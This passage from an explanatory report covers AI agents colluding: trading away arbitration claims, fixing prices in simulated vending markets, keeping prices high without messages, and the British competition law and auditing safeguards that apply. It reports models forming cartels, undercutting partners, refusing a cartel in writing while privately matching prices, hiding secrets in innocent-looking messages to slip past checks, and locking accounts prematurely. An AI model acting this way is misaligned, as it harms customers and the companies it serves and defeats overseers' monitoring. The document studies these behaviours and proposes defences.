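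Each agent can truthfully report that the rival withdrew its complaint and that its own company paid nothing. But each company is $6,000 worse off than if an arbitrator had heard both claims. Conceding both claims without a hearing would have been worth even more, $7,000 to each company.

Agents can trade claims without betraying their companies. If each company owed the other $10,000, cancelling the debts would save each $1,000 in hearing costs, and both managers would probably approve. In the example, though, the managers never saw the two claims side by side, and they had given their agents a target that a bad deal could meet. A trade can also hurt people outside both companies. When an American insurer drops a sound claim, its customer may lose the chance to recover the deductible.

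Nobody seems to have tested whether AI agents would trade arbitration claims like this. In a related experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of Claude had contradictory tasks involving the same server. The agents reached a truce while their users lost out, according to the commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026). Copies of a single model may find it easier to agree than agents from different companies.

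Telling agents to fight harder for their principals could cause other problems. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of the same experiments, describes agents that locked accounts and shut down processes before they had identified the source of a conflict.

### Simulated businesses that fixed prices

There is much more evidence that agents will cooperate against customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, in which competing models manage vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each tries to end up with as much money as possible. They can email, trade with and pay each other.

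GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed as sellers in July 2026. TechFeed reported that each knew the others were AI agents, but that human pseudonyms hid which model was which. The models bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

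Breaking the agreement was tempting because it cost so little. A bottle earned 65 cents at the agreed price and 64 cents at Sol's price, so a seller that would have sold 100 bottles at the agreed price needed to sell only 102 at Sol's to earn more.

An arbitration scheme could make such a cartel more stable. If the three agents had each put $500 in escrow, to be forfeited for undercutting, Sol would have had a good reason to keep its promise. Courts generally won't enforce a price-fixing contract, but a program holding the deposits could enforce one without a court. Arbitrators should therefore refuse to hear claims that a rival charged too little. Agents might disguise a price floor as a "quality standard", for example, so a program that checks only whether someone broke a term would be a poor safeguard.

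Earlier Claude models also fixed prices in the Arena. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. That difference could be luck, since a gap this large would appear about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to collude.

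NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* recounts that Fable 5 also refused one cartel invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Matching a public price is usually legal, so the refusal may have kept the model within the law, but customers would pay the same high price whether the sellers agreed on it or matched it.

The agents in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* could also send each other messages. The auctions lasted eight rounds, and every model tested agreed on price floors and enforced them, though nothing in the instructions suggested this.

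### Raising prices without exchanging messages

Agents can keep prices high without communicating. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that earlier pricing algorithms often needed long training before they could collude, and that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) wanted to know whether newer AI systems would collude without it. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but didn't tell them to collude or let them exchange messages. Prices still settled above the competitive level, and the wording of the instructions affected how far above.

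*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how differences between sellers affect collusion. The agents mostly ran on DeepSeek-R1 and couldn't send messages. The researchers told them to maximise either long-term or short-term profit. The competitive price is the one at which no seller would gain that round by changing its own price alone.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
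| --- | --- |
| Two agents seeking short-term profit | About 0% |
| Two agents seeking long-term profit | 22% |
| One seeking long-term and one short-term profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both seeking long-term profit | 21% |
| Three agents seeking long-term profit | 36% |
| Four agents seeking long-term profit | 11% |
| Five agents seeking long-term profit | 3% |

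If the competitive price of a road-closure file were $10,000, a 22% increase would cost each buyer an extra $2,200. Using models of different sizes barely helped, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers helped only from the fourth onwards. Prices in a market with two or three data sellers may therefore stay high even if the sellers' agents never discuss prices.

High prices don't prove that a cartel exists. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) point out that a cartel lasts only if its members punish cheating, and they test for that punishment. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round, and compare its rival's response with the rival's behavior in the original market. A seller interested only in immediate profit would match about 37% of the cut. GPT-5.2, which had a profit goal and no way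 to send messages, matched all of it, which would discourage undercutting. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level.

Tran and Yu also trained small models to set prices. Two pairs of these models charged twice their costs and earned almost the same profits, but only one pair responded to a price cut. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never carried them out. An auditor who looked only at prices, or only at what agents wrote, could therefore accuse the wrong companies.

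Keppo and colleagues reply, in effect, that high prices hurt customers whatever the cause. They are right about the harm, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. If two agents keep prices high because they misunderstand the market, stopping them from sharing information won't bring prices down.

### What competition law forbids, and who is liable

Competition law in Britain and the European Union bans agreements between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It also bans concerted practices, in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even though they have not reached an agreement. *Decision to accept binding commitments to modify a data exchange tool* (2011), by the Office of Fair Trading, a British regulator at the time, explains how these bans apply to information. A company may watch its rivals' prices and respond to them, but it may not tell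 its rivals, directly or through someone else, what it plans to charge.

When rivals share their individual plans for future prices, the law treats this as restricting competition by its nature, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that prices rose. Sharing other confidential data can also be illegal if it makes coordination easier, especially if the data is detailed and companies exchange it often. An exchange can be exempt if it makes the market more efficient, gives customers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition.

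If the vending machines had been real British businesses, Sol's proposed price floor would have been an easy case. Keppo's silent agents would be a harder one because, according to *AI and collusion* (2026) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British ban applies only to conduct that amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice. The CMA can still investigate a whole market and impose remedies without proving either. Keppo and colleagues note that the US Justice Department has pursued the software company RealPage over information-sharing that could help competitors coordinate.

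The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". The law firm Bristows reports that the CMA takes the same view in competition law, where a company is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if someone else designed the agent. A company probably couldn't escape liability by showing that no human knew about the agents' agreement. In Britain, the fine can reach 10% of annual turnover, so a company with £50 million in sales could be fined £5 million.

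The CMA warns pricing consultants that they too may break the law by passing sensitive information between rivals or by using one client's secrets to advise another. The operator of an arbitration scheme could face a similar accusation if it let members see each other's price plans.

Buyers can also form a cartel. In a hypothetical case from PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026), several companies' purchasing agents agree never to pay suppliers more than a set amount. A company whose agent joined in could face an antitrust investigation and a separate dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the deal. The company and its vendor could agree to arbitrate that dispute, but their agreement wouldn't bind the regulator.

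### What British insurers shared through WhatIf?

Well before AI agents, British motor insurers gave the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) a practical example of an information exchange. Insurers that sold policies through brokers sent their prices to SSP, a software company, about six weeks before the prices took effect, so that brokers could quote them. SSP also passed the prices to Experian, a data company, which put them into WhatIf? Private Motor, a tool that about 55 insurers subscribed to in 2007–08.

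A subscriber could look up what almost any rival would charge a particular driver in the coming month. It received these prices two to three weeks before they took effect and could still change its own. It could also enter thousands of imaginary drivers who differed in only one respect, such as age, and work out the formula behind a rival's prices.

The OFT feared that insurers could use the tool to coordinate price rises. Suppose an insurer wanted to increase a £500 premium to £550. By entering the new price early, it could see whether its rivals raised their prices too, and change its mind if they didn't. Normally it would have to risk losing customers to find out. The tool could also help insurers identify a company that had undercut the others, or target a new competitor.

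The OFT opened a formal investigation in January 2010 and closed it in December 2011 without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. Six insurers, SSP and Experian accepted limits on sharing price data for five years. A seventh insurer had an immunity agreement that already required it to stop taking part. According to the OFT's case summary, *Private motor insurance*, prices less than six months old had to be anonymous, averaged across at least five insurers, and already in use in policies that brokers were selling. The companies had first offered to restrict prices for 36 months, but the OFT accepted six after hearing that the data could help small insurers and new competitors.

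Averaging prices makes it hard to see who is cheating on a cartel. If five insurers charge £500 and one cuts its price by 20%, the average falls only to £480. The OFT found that for more than 95% of the risks it analysed, nobody could reliably distinguish a cut of this size from normal variation. If insurers could see the cheapest price on its own, they would detect even a 10% cut more than half the time.

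### Testing safeguards for an arbitration scheme

A scheme could apply the same idea by disclosing only what a case needs. To decide the road-closure dispute, an arbitrator needs the order, both logs and the time someone last confirmed each closure, but not the seller's prices for next year. However, a company claiming lost profits may have to reveal its margins and forecasts, and it could exaggerate such a claim as an excuse to show them to a rival.

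The arbitrator could read this material without showing it to the other side, as happens in arbitration between American insurers. The arbitrator there works for a third insurer, which seems fairly safe when the evidence is about a car accident, but an employee of a competing data seller shouldn't read two rivals' forecasts.

Keeping future prices out of the forum would be simpler. A program could reject documents that mention them, and companies could use separate agents for disputes and for pricing, with no shared memory. The program would catch an open proposal like Sol's but might miss a hidden message, since researchers cited by the CMA found that agents told not to share a secret could learn to conceal it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. Separate agents would help, because an agent that doesn't know its company's prices can't leak them. Neither measure would stop pricing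 agents from colluding silently in the market.

The CMA also suggests explicitly instructing pricing agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions changed GPT-5-mini's behaviour. Companies should include them, since doing so costs almost nothing, but Fable 5's written refusal suggests that a model may follow the wording of an instruction while still keeping prices high.

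Publishing anonymised outcomes would let outsiders see how often claims succeed and how often companies drop them. But a scheme shouldn't publish recent prices, because sellers could use them to catch anyone who undercuts. Anonymity is also weaker when there are few companies. If only two companies sell road-closure data, each can identify the other in any published case, and if the scheme publishes their average price, each can work out the other's exact price.

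Anonymous statistics wouldn't reveal two agents that keep doing each other favours, so an auditor would need the names. Suppose agents normally drop 10% of claims without payment, and the auditor finds two companies whose agents dropped 12 of their 40 claims against each other. If the claims are independent, an honest pair would drop at least that many about once in 2,600 times. But a scheme with 100 members has 4,950 pairs, so if each pair had 40 claims, about two honest pairs would look this suspicious by chance.

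The auditor should therefore treat the pattern only as a reason to investigate. The auditor could give the 12 dropped claims to an arbitrator who doesn't know they were dropped. If most would have succeeded, the companies have reason to worry.

A company can also test its own agent by adapting Tran and Yu's method. It gives a copy of the agent the same claim but removes the rival's claim against the company. If the copy pursues a claim that the original dropped, the original probably traded it away. The company can then decide whether it would have approved the trade. This test doesn't need the rival's cooperation, but it requires the company to keep a record of what its agent knew at the time.

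### How much to keep confidential

Keeping rivals' plans secret from each other protects customers as well as trade secrets. In Keppo's experiment, prices were lower when sellers had unequal access to price data. An arbitration scheme that published every document for the sake of openness could help sellers keep prices high.

The danger comes from hiding the agents' conduct from the people who could object to it. Each company should be able to read everything its own agent sent and received, along with a list of the claims it dropped and what it got in return. An independent auditor should see both sides' records. The scheme's confidentiality rules should say that members may report suspected collusion to a regulator. The CMA offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels. It also offers leniency to companies that come forward, including those that shared sensitive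 information through a common algorithm.

An auditor with access to every member's files could leak or sell them, so it shouldn't work for any member, and it should have to delete price data after the audit. A large scheme could also publish statistics on dropped claims, which would give outsiders some check on the auditor. A scheme for three data sellers could hardly publish anything without identifying them, so it would have to rely almost entirely on the auditor's honesty.
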